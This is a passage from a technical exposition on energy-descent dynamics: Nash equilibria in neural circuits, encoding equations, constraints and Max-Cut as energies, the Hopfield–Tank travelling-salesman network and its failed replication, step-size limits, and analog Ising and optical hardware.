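Its slope in xᵢ is Φᵢ⁻¹(xᵢ) minus the neuron's total input. The slope is negative, and xᵢ rises, exactly when the input would support a higher output than the current one. Each neuron therefore moves in the direction that would lower its own cost if the others stayed fixed. But the others also move, and they can raise its cost. A resting state where no neuron could lower its cost by changing alone is called a Nash equilibrium in game theory.

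Because the recipe works for every W, the existence of these costs cannot by itself show that a network settles. Betteti and colleagues' analysis of the Wilson–Cowan model, a classic circuit with one excitatory and one inhibitory population, makes this plain. Their version clips both activities to the range from 0 to 1. The two costs combine into a single function that the excitatory population descends and the inhibitory one ascends, as in Seung and colleagues' networks. With the weights that they use in one simulation, the outcome depends on the strength w of self-excitation:

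| Self-excitation w | Behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| below 1 | one equilibrium, reached from every start and for every input |
| 1 to 2.5 | spirals into an interior equilibrium, if the input places one there |
| 2.5 to 7.1 | a lasting oscillation, for the same inputs |
| above 7.1 | rests at the edge of the range, at a point that depends on the start |

The value 2.5 is 2 plus the strength of self-inhibition, which is 0.5 in this simulation. Between 1 and 2.5, the circuit rests at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium, because the excitatory population is at a maximum of its own cost and only inhibitory feedback keeps it there. Between 2.5 and 7.1, for the same inputs, the circuit keeps oscillating even though each population moves downhill on its own cost at every instant.

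## Writing a task as an energy

The flows so far were defined for a given energy. A designer starts with a task and needs an energy whose minima are its solutions. Standard encodings exist for equations, constraints and yes/no choices, but with each of them the state can settle at a minimum that does not solve the task.

### Equations as a sum of squares

Any set of equations can take the form F(x) = 0, with one component of F for each equation. The obvious energy generalises the misfit ½‖Ax − b‖² of the 2×2 example:

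E = ½‖F(x)‖².

The gradient of the energy ½‖F‖² is JᵀF, where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of first derivatives of F. The gradient flow stops wherever JᵀF = 0. If J is square and invertible there, F must be zero and the state is a solution. If J has no inverse, the flow can stop with F ≠ 0.

Even a single equation can produce such a false answer. F(x) = x³ − 3x + 3 has one root, at about −2.10. Its slope is also zero at x = 1, where F = 1. Every trajectory that starts to the right of −1 converges to x = 1, which is an asymptotically stable minimum with energy ½ but not a root.

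Power-flow calculations are more complicated. Grid operators use them to find the voltage at every node from the power that generators supply and loads draw. In a toy version, a 1-volt source feeds a load through a 1-ohm line. If the voltage at the load is V, the current is 1 − V and the load draws power V(1 − V). For the load to draw a given power p, V must satisfy F(V) = V(1 − V) − p = 0.

| Power drawn p | Minima of E | Energy there |
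| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.16 | V = 0.8 and V = 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | V = 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.30 | V = 0.5 | 0.00125 |

With p = 0.16 both minima solve the equation, but the lower one is undesirable because the line wastes four times as much power as the load receives. The state settles at the lower one if it starts below V = 0.5 and at the higher one if it starts above. With p = 0.25 the Jacobian vanishes at the solution and the energy is ½(V − ½)⁴, so the state approaches the solution at a slow power-law rate. With p = 0.30 the line cannot deliver the power and no solution exists, but the state still settles at V = 0.5.

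Squaring the equations also makes a narrow bowl narrower. In the 2×2 example, using the misfit as the energy changes the curvatures from 3 and 1 to 9 and 1. Preconditioning with M = (JᵀJ)⁻¹ removes the problem. The flow becomes ẋ = −J⁻¹F, a continuous form of Newton's method, and every component of F decays like e^(−t). But this flow requires J to be invertible along the whole path. In the cubic example, a state starting at x = 2 reaches x = 1 after 1.6 time units, as F falls from 5 to 1. At x = 1, J is zero and the velocity becomes infinite.

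Liu (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Neural Dynamics*, applies the sum-of-squares encoding to standard test grids with 14 to 300 nodes. Liu argues that the gradient flow, unlike Newton's method, does not depend on J being invertible. The flow never inverts J, but it can stop without reaching a solution at states where J has no inverse.

Liu, however, gets answers from a feedforward network instead of running this flow. The network maps changes in load directly to voltages, and Liu trains it by adjusting its weights to lower E averaged over many sampled loads. Because the descent is in the weights, the Lyapunov property guarantees nothing about the answer for a new load. The network also gives only one output per input, so it cannot return both solutions when there are two.

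The results are good on some grids and poor on the largest. Liu writes that the method "ensures solutions strictly satisfy physical constraints", but the typical power mismatch per node is 0.7 megavolt-amperes on the 118-node grid and 9.6 on the 300-node grid. The largest voltage error is 0.03% of the nominal voltage on the 118-node grid and 48% on the 300-node grid, where Liu acknowledges that the phase angles also degrade. For the 14-node grid, Liu reports an average voltage error five times the maximum error, so at least one of the two figures is wrong. The encoding makes inaccurate solutions easy to detect, because a true solution has energy zero and anyone can evaluate E at the proposed answer.

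### Constraints as penalties

Many tasks ask for the lowest cost among the states that satisfy some constraints. The simplest encoding adds to the cost a penalty that grows with the violation. Take the cost ½(x² + y²) with the constraint x + y = 2, whose answer is (1, 1). The energy

E = ½(x² + y²) + ½β(x + y − 2)²

has its minimum at x = y = 2β/(1 + 2β), which is 0.952 for β = 10 and 0.995 for β = 100. The minimum never reaches the constraint line, because a squared penalty exerts no force where the violation is zero, while the cost keeps pulling. A larger β brings it closer but steepens the bowl in one direction. The curvatures are 1 and 1 + 2β, so at β = 100 one direction settles 201 times faster than the other.

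Hopfield and Tank's *"Neural" Computation of Decisions in Optimization Problems* (1985) uses penalties to write the travelling salesman problem as the energy of a Hopfield network. The problem is to find the shortest closed tour that visits each of n cities once. The network has n² neurons in a square array, with one row per city and one column per position in the tour. The output v_Xi of the neuron in row X and column i is 1 if city X comes i-th, and 0 if not. A valid tour has exactly one 1 in every row and every column. With ten cities there are 100 neurons and 181,440 different tours, ignoring starting city and direction.

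The energy is the sum of four terms:

| Term | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| (A/2) Σ_X Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) v_Xi v_Xj | penalises a city in two positions |
| (B/2) Σ_i Σ_X Σ_(Y≠X) v_Xi v_Yi | penalises two cities in one position |
| (C/2) (Σ_X Σ_i v_Xi − n₀)² | pulls the total output towards n₀ |
| (D/2) Σ_X Σ_(Y≠X) Σ_i d_XY v_Xi (v_Y,i+1 + v_Y,i−1) | adds D times the length of the tour |

Here d_XY is the distance between cities X and Y, and positions wrap around, so the last one is next to the first. All the terms are quadratic in the outputs, so their coefficients directly give the connection strengths and constant inputs. Without the first two terms, the network could turn on the wrong neurons, and without the third it could turn off every neuron and reach a tour length of zero.

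For ten cities Hopfield and Tank used A = B = D = 500, C = 200 and n₀ = 15, although a valid tour has a total output of 10. The small example above explains why they needed the larger target. When the amplifiers respond very steeply, a pattern of zeros and ones is stable if the energy falls as each "on" output rises and rises as each "off" output rises. In a valid tour, the slope of E for an "on" neuron is

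C(10 − n₀) + D(d₁ + d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from its city to the previous and next stops. With n₀ = 10 this is positive, so every "on" output would start to fall. With n₀ = 15 it is −1000 + 500(d₁ + d₂), which is negative unless the two legs add up to 2 or more. The cities lie in a square with sides of length 1, so that is rare. For an "off" neuron the slope is

A + B + C(10 − n₀) + D(d₃ + d₄) = 500(d₃ + d₄),

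where d₃ and d₄ are the distances from its city to the stops before and after that position. The penalties cancel exactly, and only the distances keep the neuron off.

The same slopes show that valid tours are not the only resting states. Suppose the network leaves out city Z and visits X twice in a row. The second X incurs one row penalty, so its slope is 500 − 1000 plus 500 times the distance from X to the next stop, and it stays on if that distance is below 1. Z stays off if its distances to the two neighbouring stops add up to more than 1 at every position, which can happen for a city in a far corner. The penalties also make nearly all valid tours stable, whether long or short.

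Smith reports in *Neural Networks for Combinatorial Optimization* that 16 of Hopfield and Tank's 20 simulations of a ten-city problem, each begun from a random start, ended in valid tours, and about half of the 20 found one of the two shortest tours. The 30-city problem needed 900 neurons, and Hopfield and Tank found no parameter values that reliably produced valid tours. Smith says in one passage that their best 30-city tour was about 40% longer than the best known, and in another that it was 19% longer.

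### The failed replication

Wilson and Pawley (1988), in *On the stability of the Travelling Salesman Problem algorithm*, report that they could not scale the method up to problems of practical size and that no refinement they tried was satisfactory. According to Smith, they began with 64 cities and found no parameter values that gave a valid tour, so they returned to the ten-city problem with Hopfield and Tank's own parameters. Of 100 random starts, 15 ended in valid tours, 45 froze in invalid states and 40 had not converged after 1,000 iterations. The valid tours were only slightly better than tours picked at random, as one would expect if nearly every valid tour is a resting state. With ten randomly placed cities, 8% of the runs gave valid tours.

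Luck is an unlikely explanation for Hopfield and Tank's results, although Wilson and Pawley thought they had been very fortunate in their few simulations. If each run had a 15% chance of ending in a valid tour, the probability of 16 or more in 20 would be about two in ten billion. Even if all 40 of Wilson and Pawley's unfinished runs had eventually reached valid tours, the probability would be about 2%. A difference in procedure is more plausible, since Hopfield and Tank did not publish how they simulated the circuit or when they stopped a run. The replication therefore shows that the published energy and parameters are not enough to reproduce the ten-city results, but not that those results were wrong.

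One of their attempted repairs was to give each city a positive distance to itself, to deter two visits in a row. In the formulas above, that would raise the slope of a neuron whose city already occupies the next position, but the change did not significantly help. Other researchers mapped the parameter values that lead to valid tours. Smith describes experiments by Hegde and colleagues in which the region of workable values narrowed as the number of cities grew, and an analysis by Kamgar-Parsi and colleagues of the conditions under which a valid tour is stable.

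A more successful repair, due to Aiyer and to Gee, replaces the separate penalties with a single one. The requirement that every row and column add up to 1 is a set of linear equations, Av = b, whose solutions form a flat subspace. The new energy is the tour cost plus (γ/2) times the squared distance from v to that subspace. Only γ needs choosing, and a large value holds the state to the subspace while the cost moves it within the subspace. The subspace also contains arrays that are not tours, such as the one with 1/n in every place. A further term, δ Σ v(1 − v), is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so it pushes each output to 0 or 1. The only points in the subspace with every output at 0 or 1 are valid tours. Smith concludes that this essentially guarantees validity. The tour may still be long, because the cost can have many local minima among the valid tours.

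Durbin and Willshaw's elastic net of 1987 avoids the validity problem by using a different state, a closed loop of points in the plane of the cities. One energy term pulls the loop towards every city, and the other is the sum of the squared distances between neighbouring points. Because the loop is always a closed path, the energy needs no row and column penalties. According to Smith, the net found the best known tour of Hopfield and Tank's 30 cities in 1,000 iterations. The encoding works only for cities whose distances come from positions in a plane, whereas the neuron array accepts any table of distances.

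### Keeping the velocity feasible

A flow can prevent constraint violations instead of penalising them. A projected gradient flow replaces −∇E with the nearest velocity that does not lead out of the permitted set. For the constraint x ≥ 0, each coordinate follows its component of −∇E unless it is at zero and that component is negative, in which case its velocity is set to zero. The energy still falls at the rate ‖ẋ‖², and the flow stops at the critical points of the constrained problem, where no permitted direction decreases E to first order.

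The velocity has to be projected onto the directions permitted at the current state. Montanari and colleagues instead describe projecting it onto the constraint set itself. If that set is the interval from 1 to 2, the projected velocity is always at least 1, so the state would always move right and leave the interval.

Take the energy ½(x + 1)² with x ≥ 0, whose constrained minimum is at 0. From x = 1 the state reaches 0 after 0.69 time units with a velocity of −1, and the velocity then jumps to 0. Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, point out that such discontinuities complicate the theory, and they propose a continuous version, the safe gradient flow. It limits how fast the state may approach the boundary and otherwise changes the gradient flow as little as possible. In the example the rule is

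ẋ = max(−(x + 1), −αx),

with a constant α > 0. For α = 10 the state follows the ordinary gradient flow down to x = 1/9 and then slows, approaching zero like e^(−10t). As α grows, the rule turns into the projected flow.

Allibhoy and Cortés prove, under conditions on the constraints, that the permitted set is invariant and asymptotically stable and that the equilibria are exactly the critical points of the constrained problem. If the flow starts inside the set, a user can therefore stop it at any time and have a permitted state, which a penalty method does not offer. The flow can also start outside the set, but the objective is sure to fall only inside it, so it is no longer a Lyapunov function. In the example, a state at −0.5 moves up to 0, and its energy rises from 0.125 to 0.5.

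### Proximal flow and a network that finds sparse answers

Proximal flow handles constraints continuously in another way, and for some tasks the resulting equations are those of a neural network. It minimises a sum f + g, in which f is smooth and g is convex but may have corners, or be infinite outside the permitted set. The proximal operator of g takes a point y to

prox(y) = the z that minimises g(z) + ½‖z − y‖²,

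a compromise between lowering g and staying near y. The flow is

ẋ = −x + prox(x − ∇f(x)).

The state moves towards the point p that it would reach by taking one gradient step on f and then applying the operator.

To see that f + g falls, let d = p − x be the velocity. Because p solves the small minimisation problem and g is convex, g(p) − g(x) ≤ −‖d‖² − ∇f·d. Convexity also means that g changes along the motion at a rate of at most g(p) − g(x), while f changes at the rate ∇f·d. The sum f + g therefore changes at a rate of at most −‖d‖². This is the descent identity with an inequality in place of the equality, and it holds even if f is not convex. If f is also convex, every equilibrium is a global minimum of f + g.

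As an example, suppose a signal u is to be rebuilt as a mixture of a few patterns from a dictionary. The patterns are the columns Θᵢ of a matrix Θ, each of length 1, and xᵢ ≥ 0 is the amount of pattern i. The task loss is

L = ½‖u − Θx‖² + λΣxᵢ, with x ≥ 0,

where λ > 0 sets the price of using a pattern. The network follows in three steps.

1. Let f = ½‖u − Θx‖². Then ∇f = Θᵀ(Θx − u), so the gradient step leads to y = (I − ΘᵀΘ)x + Θᵀu.
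2. Let g be λΣxᵢ for x ≥ 0 and infinite otherwise. Its proximal operator works on one coordinate at a time and minimises λz + ½(z − yᵢ)² over z ≥ 0. The minimum is at z = yᵢ − λ if that is positive and at 0 if not, which is ReLU(yᵢ − λ), the output of a rectified linear unit.
3. Putting the two together gives ẋ = −x + ReLU((I − ΘᵀΘ)x + Θᵀu − λ).

Each neuron i receives the match between its pattern and the signal, minus λ, minus Θᵢ·Θⱼ times the activity of each other neuron j. The neurons have no connections to themselves because the columns of Θ have length 1. Montanari and colleagues print this network with a loss that lacks the factor ½, and the network minimises that loss only if λ is doubled in the loss. For example, with a single neuron, Θ = 1, u = 1 and λ = 0.4, the network settles at 0.6, but the printed loss has its minimum at 0.8.

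An example with two neurons shows how the network leaves out a redundant pattern. The patterns are Θ₁ = (1, 0) and Θ₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the signal is u = (1, 0), and λ = 0.1. Pattern 1 matches the signal exactly, while pattern 2 overlaps with it by 0.6. Both activities rise from rest. The second neuron would settle at 0.5 on its own, but the first suppresses it, so its activity peaks at 0.18 after about one time unit and falls back to zero. The network settles at (0.9, 0).

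The exact mixture is (1, 0), but the penalty λ biases the answer by lowering the first coefficient to 0.9. The answer may also not be unique. Montanari and colleagues state that such a network converges exponentially to a single equilibrium when I − W is positive definite, where W holds the connection weights. Here I − W = ΘᵀΘ, which cannot be positive definite when the dictionary has more patterns than the signal has components, as is usual in this task. If two columns are identical, any division of the activity between them gives the same energy, and the starting state determines which one the network reaches.

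### When the energy is not the cost

The derivation assumes that every neuron's activity decays at the same rate, 1. Suppose that neuron i decays at the rate dᵢ instead, so that ẋᵢ = −dᵢxᵢ + ReLU(Iᵢ), where Iᵢ is its total input in the network above. The network still descends an energy, but a different one:

E = L + ½Σ(dᵢ − 1)xᵢ².

The derivative of E with respect to xᵢ is dᵢxᵢ − Iᵢ. If Iᵢ is positive, the velocity is minus this derivative. If Iᵢ is negative or zero, the activity falls or stays at zero while the derivative is positive or zero. E therefore cannot rise in either case.

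The network therefore settles reliably, but at the minimum of E rather than of L. In the single-neuron example with λ = 0.4, a decay rate of 2 puts the equilibrium at 0.3, although L is lowest at 0.6. A proof of convergence would not reveal the error, because E is a valid Lyapunov function. Giving each neuron a connection to itself of strength dᵢ − 1 corrects the error by cancelling the extra term.

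Neurons that respond at different speeds, as in τᵢẋᵢ = −xᵢ + ReLU(Iᵢ), do not cause this problem, because the time constants τᵢ change only the motion, as in the preconditioned flows. An unequal balance between leak and input does change the answer.

### Yes/no choices as phases

Variables with only two values need a different treatment, because a flow moves continuously. One option is to represent them with sigmoid outputs that are pushed to 0 and 1, and another is to use the phases of coupled oscillators. An oscillator's phase is its position in its cycle, measured here relative to a common rhythm. Phase 0 can represent one value and phase π, half a cycle later, the other.

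The standard example is Max-Cut, which asks for a division of a graph's nodes into two groups such that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Let σᵢ = ±1 record the group of node i. The sum of σᵢσⱼ over all edges equals the number of uncut edges minus the number of cut edges, so the best cut minimises it. This sum is an Ising energy, named after a model of magnetism, and engineers call a network of oscillators built to lower it an oscillator Ising machine. Replacing σᵢσⱼ by cos(φᵢ − φⱼ) gives the energy

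E = Σ cos(φᵢ − φⱼ) + κΣ sin²φᵢ,

where the first sum runs over the edges. The second term vanishes at the phases 0 and π and is positive elsewhere. In hardware it comes from a signal injected at twice the oscillators' frequency, and κ is the strength of that signal.

The best cuts of a triangle separate one node from the other two, which cuts two of the three edges and gives E = −1. With all nodes in one group, E = 3. At κ = 0, however, the minimum is E = −3/2, reached when the three phases are 120° apart and each cosine is −½. These phases are not at 0 and π, so they encode no cut. Up to a constant, the energy at κ = 0 is that of the mutually repelling oscillators that Sclosa studied.

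Raising κ moves the minimum towards a cut. For κ below ½, the state with phases a, −a and π, where cos a = 1/(2(1 − κ)), has a lower energy than any cut. The angle a falls from 60° at κ = 0 to 48° at κ = ¼ and 0° at κ = ½, where the state becomes a cut.

The Hessian shows which cuts are stable. At a state where every phase is 0 or π, its off-diagonal entry for an edge is σᵢσⱼ, and its diagonal entry for node i is 2κ plus the number of cut edges at i minus the number of uncut ones. For the triangle this gives:

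| State | E | Eigenvalues of the Hessian | Stable for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one node against two | −1 | 2κ, 2κ − 1, 2κ + 3 | κ > ½ |
| all nodes in one group | 3 | 2κ, 2κ − 3, 2κ − 3 | κ > 1.5 |

Between 0.5 and 1.5, all the best cuts are stable, but the state with no cut, where all three nodes are in one group, is not. Above 1.5, the machine can also settle in that state.

At κ = 1, one path out of the uncut state has a simple formula. If the phases start at a, −a and 0, with a small, they keep this form while a follows ȧ = sin a, and the energy is 1 + 2cos a. Starting from 0.01 rad, a passes 90° after 5.3 time units and comes within 0.1 rad of 180° after 8.3. By then the first two oscillators are in one group and the third is in the other, and the energy has fallen from 3 to nearly −1.

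### Low energy and stability

The triangle illustrates a general relation in the account of Montanari and colleagues. They write the Hessian at a two-valued state σ as L(σ) + 2κI, where L(σ) is the signed Laplacian, the matrix of edge terms just described. The sum of its diagonal entries is the number of cut edges minus the number of uncut ones, counted twice, once from each end. If h is the Ising energy, this sum is −2h. The N eigenvalues of the Hessian therefore have the average

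−2h/N + 2κ.

States with lower energy have higher average curvature. The identity holds for every state of every graph, though Montanari and colleagues present it as a theorem about expected eigenvalues in random graphs. At the triangle's best cuts, for example, the average curvature is ⅔ + 2κ.

However, stability depends on the smallest eigenvalue, which the average does not determine. If a fourth node d is attached to node c of the triangle by a single edge, the graph still has three best cuts, each with energy −2 and one triangle edge uncut. If the uncut edge is the one between a and b, the smallest eigenvalue of L is −1, so the state is stable only if κ > 0.5. If the uncut edge touches c, the smallest eigenvalue is −0.81 and κ > 0.41 is enough. At κ = 0.45 the machine can therefore rest at two of the three best cuts but not at the third. Montanari and colleagues say only that low-energy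 states tend to be more stable. A designer can use κ to destabilise many poor states, but no value is sure to separate the best cut from all the others.

In a complete graph, every pair of nodes shares an edge. If S is the difference in size between the two groups, the energy is (S² − N)/2, and for three or more nodes the state is stable if κ > |S|/2 and unstable if κ < |S|/2. The energy and the threshold both increase with |S|, so as κ rises, states become stable exactly in order of energy, starting with the most balanced divisions. The triangle's two thresholds correspond to S = 1 and S = 3.

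### A limit in which the Hessian test fails

*Mean-Field Oscillator Ising Machines* (Venkatakrishnan, Emerick and colleagues, first posted in August 2026) studies this model as the number of oscillators N goes to infinity. Every pair has the same coupling K/N, and K_s is the strength written here as κ. Positive K makes the oscillators repel, as in Max-Cut. In the limit, every trajectory approaches a set of equilibria, and in each equilibrium the phases form at most four clusters. Except at K/K_s = −2, where the coupling is attractive, only equilibria with every phase at 0 or π can pass the Hessian test.

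For repelling oscillators, the test depends on the fraction m of phases at 0. If K/K_s is below 2, every division passes. Above 2, a division passes only if |2m − 1| is less than 2K_s/K, so at K/K_s = 4, m must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. This is the complete-graph rule κ > |S|/2 in other units, so it holds exactly even for the triangle.

A positive definite Hessian guarantees asymptotic stability in a finite system, but not in the infinite one. The energy of a division is

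E = ½K(2m − 1)² − ½K_s,

which changes continuously with m. Suppose that m is above ½ and that a small fraction ε of the oscillators moves from 0 to π. The new state is also an equilibrium, and its energy is lower. Its root-mean-square distance from the old one is π√ε, which can be as small as one likes. States of lower energy therefore lie arbitrarily close to the original state, although its Hessian has only positive eigenvalues, all above a fixed positive number.

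The Hessian describes how the energy changes when the state moves a little way along a fixed direction. The energy rises at first along every direction, but the distance over which it rises shrinks to zero as the direction involves fewer oscillators. This distance has a positive minimum in a finite-dimensional space but not in an infinite-dimensional one. Venkatakrishnan and colleagues call these states directional local minima. The Łojasiewicz inequality fails for the same reason, so they leave open whether every trajectory in the infinite-dimensional limit converges to a single equilibrium.

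Real machines have finitely many oscillators and an analytic energy, so the earlier theorems apply and almost every starting point converges to a local minimum. The large-N limit still matters for how large a disturbance these machines tolerate. Moving a single oscillator by half a cycle changes the state by a root-mean-square distance of 0.22 when N = 200 and 0.022 when N = 20,000. In a large network, a stable division can withstand a small shift of all the phases but fail after a large shift of a few, even though the latter is tiny by this measure.

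Venkatakrishnan and colleagues checked the thresholds on four kinds of random graph. In the case they describe, the graphs had 200 nodes and edge probabilities between 0.5 and 1. They started each simulation close to a randomly chosen two-valued state and recorded the final fraction m, which agreed closely with the predicted stable range. A designer can use the thresholds to work out how strong the injected signal must be for the phases to settle at readable values, but not to predict which cut the machine will find, because the limiting energy depends only on m and is the same for every division with the same group sizes.

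## Running the dynamics in steps and in hardware

The flows described so far run in continuous time. A digital computer can only approximate them in steps, and an analog device runs them on imperfect parts. Either the steps or the imperfections can break a guarantee that holds for the ideal flow.

### How long a step can be

On a digital computer the gradient flow becomes the rule

x_next = x − h∇E(x).

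The Euler method computes the velocity at the current state and moves the state in a straight line at that velocity for a time h, although the true velocity changes along the way. For a gradient flow, this is the gradient descent in the saddle-point theorems above.

Whether the energy still falls depends on how quickly the slope changes. Let Λ be a number that the curvature of E never exceeds in any direction. Along the line x − s∇E(x), the energy starts out falling at the rate ‖∇E‖² per unit of s, and its second derivative is at most Λ‖∇E‖². Integrating twice from s = 0 to s = h gives

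E(x_next) ≤ E(x) − h‖∇E‖² + ½Λh²‖∇E‖² = E(x) − h(1 − Λh/2)‖∇E‖².

The term h‖∇E‖² is the fall in energy that the descent identity would give over a time h if the slope stayed constant. The term with Λ is the most that curvature can reduce this fall. The energy therefore falls at every step, except at critical points, as long as h is below 2/Λ. The guaranteed fall is largest at h = 1/Λ.

In the 2×2 example the largest curvature is 3, so the step size limit is ⅔. Starting from the origin, a step size of ⅓ reaches the answer (1,1) in one step, because the line from the origin to the answer lies along the direction with curvature 3. With a step size of ⅔, the state alternates between the origin and (2,2), which have the same energy. With a larger step size, the state moves further from the answer at every step.

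The inequality also holds for every step shorter than h, so the energy never exceeds its starting value on the straight line between one state and the next. The state therefore cannot jump over an energy barrier. The barrier argument for strict minima still applies if Λ bounds the curvature around the minimum and h is below 2/Λ.

A minimum that is stable under the continuous flow can become unstable when the steps are too long. For the one-variable double well, the rule with step size h is x_next = x + h(x − x³). The curvature at x = 1 is 2, so each step multiplies a small displacement from 1 by 1 − 2h. The displacement shrinks when h is below 1 and grows when h is above 1. With h = 1.2, a state that starts near 1 ends up alternating between 0.73 and 1.14, and its energy rises from 0.02 to 0.05 at every second step.

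Steps can also send the state to a different minimum. The curvature of the double well, 3x² − 1, has no upper bound, so no step length is safe from every starting point. With h = 0.5, a state at 2 jumps to −1, although the flow would carry it to +1. A state at 3 jumps to −9 and then to 351.

Progress can be slow even with a safe step size. On the narrow bowl ½(100x² + y²), each step multiplies x by 1 − 100h and y by 1 − h. x shrinks only if h is below 0.02, so y loses less than 2% of its value per step. The best choice is h = 2/101, which makes the two factors −99/101 and 99/101. Each step then reduces the distance to the minimum by about 2%, so cutting it by a factor of 1,000 takes ln(1000)/ln(101/99) ≈ 345 steps. On other bowls, the same reduction takes about 3.5 times as many steps as the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Preconditioning with the inverse Hessian removes the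 dependence on this ratio, and a single step of h = 1 then reaches the minimum. With momentum, a stepwise version of the ball with friction, the number of steps depends on the square root of the ratio instead. With the best settings, momentum needs roughly a tenth as many steps on this bowl.

### Energies with corners

The slope jumps at a corner, so no Λ exists and the limit 2/Λ gives no usable step. The simplest case is E = |x|, whose flow is ẋ = −sign(x). *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (Cortés, 2009) gives the solution, which moves at speed 1 and reaches zero after a time equal to its starting distance from zero. With steps of 0.1, a state that starts at 0.25 goes to 0.15 and 0.05, then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 instead of reaching zero. A state that starts at 0.001 jumps out to −0.099.

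Josz therefore defines stability for discrete steps in a way that lets the maximum step size depend on the accuracy wanted. A point is stable if, for every ε, there are a distance δ and a maximum step size such that any state starting within δ of the point stays within ε of it, for every sequence of step sizes below the maximum. The minimum of |x| meets this definition, because steps shorter than ε cannot carry the state further than ε from zero. The minimum would fail if the step sizes were fixed before ε was chosen, however small they were.

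The problem can occur even when the slope is continuous. The energy ⅔|x|^(3/2) has zero slope at its minimum but infinite curvature there. Its flow, ẋ = −sign(x)√|x|, is stable at zero, but Josz gives it as an example of a flow that loses stability under any constant step size. A step of length h moves every nonzero state within h²/4 of zero farther away, and the state ends up alternating between h²/4 and −h²/4. With h = 0.1 the error is 0.0025, which many users would accept.

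Josz proves that a strict minimum is stable in this sense even when the energy has corners. The main condition is that the energies of other critical points do not come arbitrarily close to the energy of the minimum. For the state to converge to the minimum as well, the step sizes must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. If the sum were finite, the state could stop before reaching the minimum.

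The theorem also covers some minima that are not strict, such as the point (1,1) for E = |xy − 1|, which is zero along a hyperbola. The flow keeps x² − y² constant, so where it stops on the hyperbola depends on where it started. A finite step of length h instead multiplies x² − y² by 1 − h². A thousand steps of 0.1 shrink it by a factor of more than 20,000, so a state that starts near (2, ½) drifts along the hyperbola until it is close to (1,1), where E rises least steeply on either side. Josz's proof uses a second function that the steps never increase, in this case |x² − y²|, and requires the point to be a strict minimum of the sum of the two functions. Josz is motivated by the training of neural networks, which researchers believe settles near flat minima of the loss.

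### One unit at a time, or all at once

A network of two-valued units cannot take small steps, because each unit either flips or stays the same. Each unit σᵢ is +1 or −1, and the network has symmetric weights Wᵢⱼ, no self-connections and energy −½ΣWᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ. The update rule sets each unit to the sign of its input, Iᵢ = ΣWᵢⱼσⱼ. The part of the energy that involves unit i is −σᵢIᵢ. If the unit flips, this part goes from |Iᵢ| to −|Iᵢ|, so the energy falls by 2|Iᵢ|. Because the network has finitely many states, it must eventually stop if units update one at a time.

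When all units update at once, the network may never settle. Suppose two units are joined by a weight of 1 and start at (1,−1). Each unit's input is the other unit's value, so both flip to give (−1,1), then flip back, and the cycle repeats for ever with the energy at its maximum of 1. Flipping only one unit would have made the two agree, which would have lowered the energy by 2 and brought the network to rest. The cycle occurs because each unit's update is calculated as if the other unit stayed fixed, but both change.

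If the weights are symmetric and no unit's input is exactly zero, simultaneous updates always end at a fixed point or in a two-state cycle like this alternation. This is because they never increase the quantity −Σσᵢ(t)Wᵢⱼσⱼ(t−1), and they leave it unchanged only if the state at t+1 equals the state at t−1. Updating all units at once is also an Euler step of length 1 for the flow ẋ = −x + sign(Wx), so the alternation is another result of a step that is too long.

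Updating units one at a time is safe but slow. *Intrinsic annealing in a hybrid memristor-magnetic tunnel junction Ising machine* describes a device that solved a weighted Max-Cut problem on 24 nodes with 7,200 sequential updates, 300 per node. Three runs all reached the best cut that software had found beforehand. A computer passed the signals between the device's units during these runs.

In a circuit with continuous voltages, all units can change together without this problem. *A 64-Spin All-to-All CMOS Ising Machine with Landscape Perturbation* (Salim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that stores each of 64 two-valued variables, or spins, as the voltage on a capacitor. The voltage rises or falls in proportion to the spin's input, and the spin flips when the voltage crosses half the supply voltage. The voltages cross at different moments, so in effect the spins flip one at a time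 and each flip lowers the energy.

This reasoning assumes that the units react to one another without delay. A delay d in the feedback acts much like a step. The delayed equation ẋ(t) = −λx(t − d) settles only if λd is below π/2, so an analog device whose dynamics are too fast for the delay in its wiring oscillates, as gradient descent does when its step is too long.

### Why settling time is not the cost

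The flow ẋ = −c∇E(x) follows the same path as the plain gradient flow, c times as fast. In theory, a designer can make the settling time as short as desired by raising c, so settling time alone does not measure how much work the computation takes. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, report factors of about 100 to 10,000 for two current machines from anabrid, a manufacturer that employs several of them, and more than a million for some single-chip systems.

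They propose the length of the path as a better measure, because it does not change with speed. A theorem supports this choice for flows whose right-hand sides are polynomials. Such a flow can compute a function along a path of polynomial length if and only if a digital computer can compute it in polynomial time. The computer's memory corresponds to the precision with which the flow must hold its state.

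The difficulty of the narrow bowl shows in the precision it requires and hardly at all in the path length, which is about 2 from (1,1) however unequal the curvatures are. A device comes to rest where its inexact version of the gradient is zero. If each component of the gradient is off by 0.01, the state rests 0.0001 from the minimum in x and 0.01 from it in y. The position error in each direction is the gradient error divided by the curvature, so the direction that settles most slowly is also the least accurate.

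Raising c also has drawbacks in hardware. In Salim and colleagues' chip, each voltage changes at a rate equal to a current divided by a capacitance. Doubling all the currents halves the run time but roughly doubles the power, so the energy per run hardly changes. Smaller capacitors would also speed up the circuit, but thermal noise would disturb their voltages more.

Reading the answer from an analog computer can take longer than the computer takes to settle. Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025) describe a machine they built at Microsoft Research in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*. It settles in about 180 nanoseconds when it classifies an image, but they then sample its output for 6.4 microseconds, about 35 times as long, to reduce the effect of noise. To fit smooth curves, they also repeated each run 11 times and averaged the results.

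A circuit can solve Ax = b by storing the matrix A in a crossbar, a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. The voltages on the columns represent x, so by Ohm's law the current that collects on each row is the corresponding entry of Ax. An amplifier on each row compares this current with b and feeds its output back to a column until the difference is zero. Ulmann and colleagues describe the solving time as constant, whatever the size of the matrix. If the circuit follows ẋ = c(b − Ax), the time depends on the smallest curvature, so it stays constant only if that curvature does not shrink as the matrix grows.

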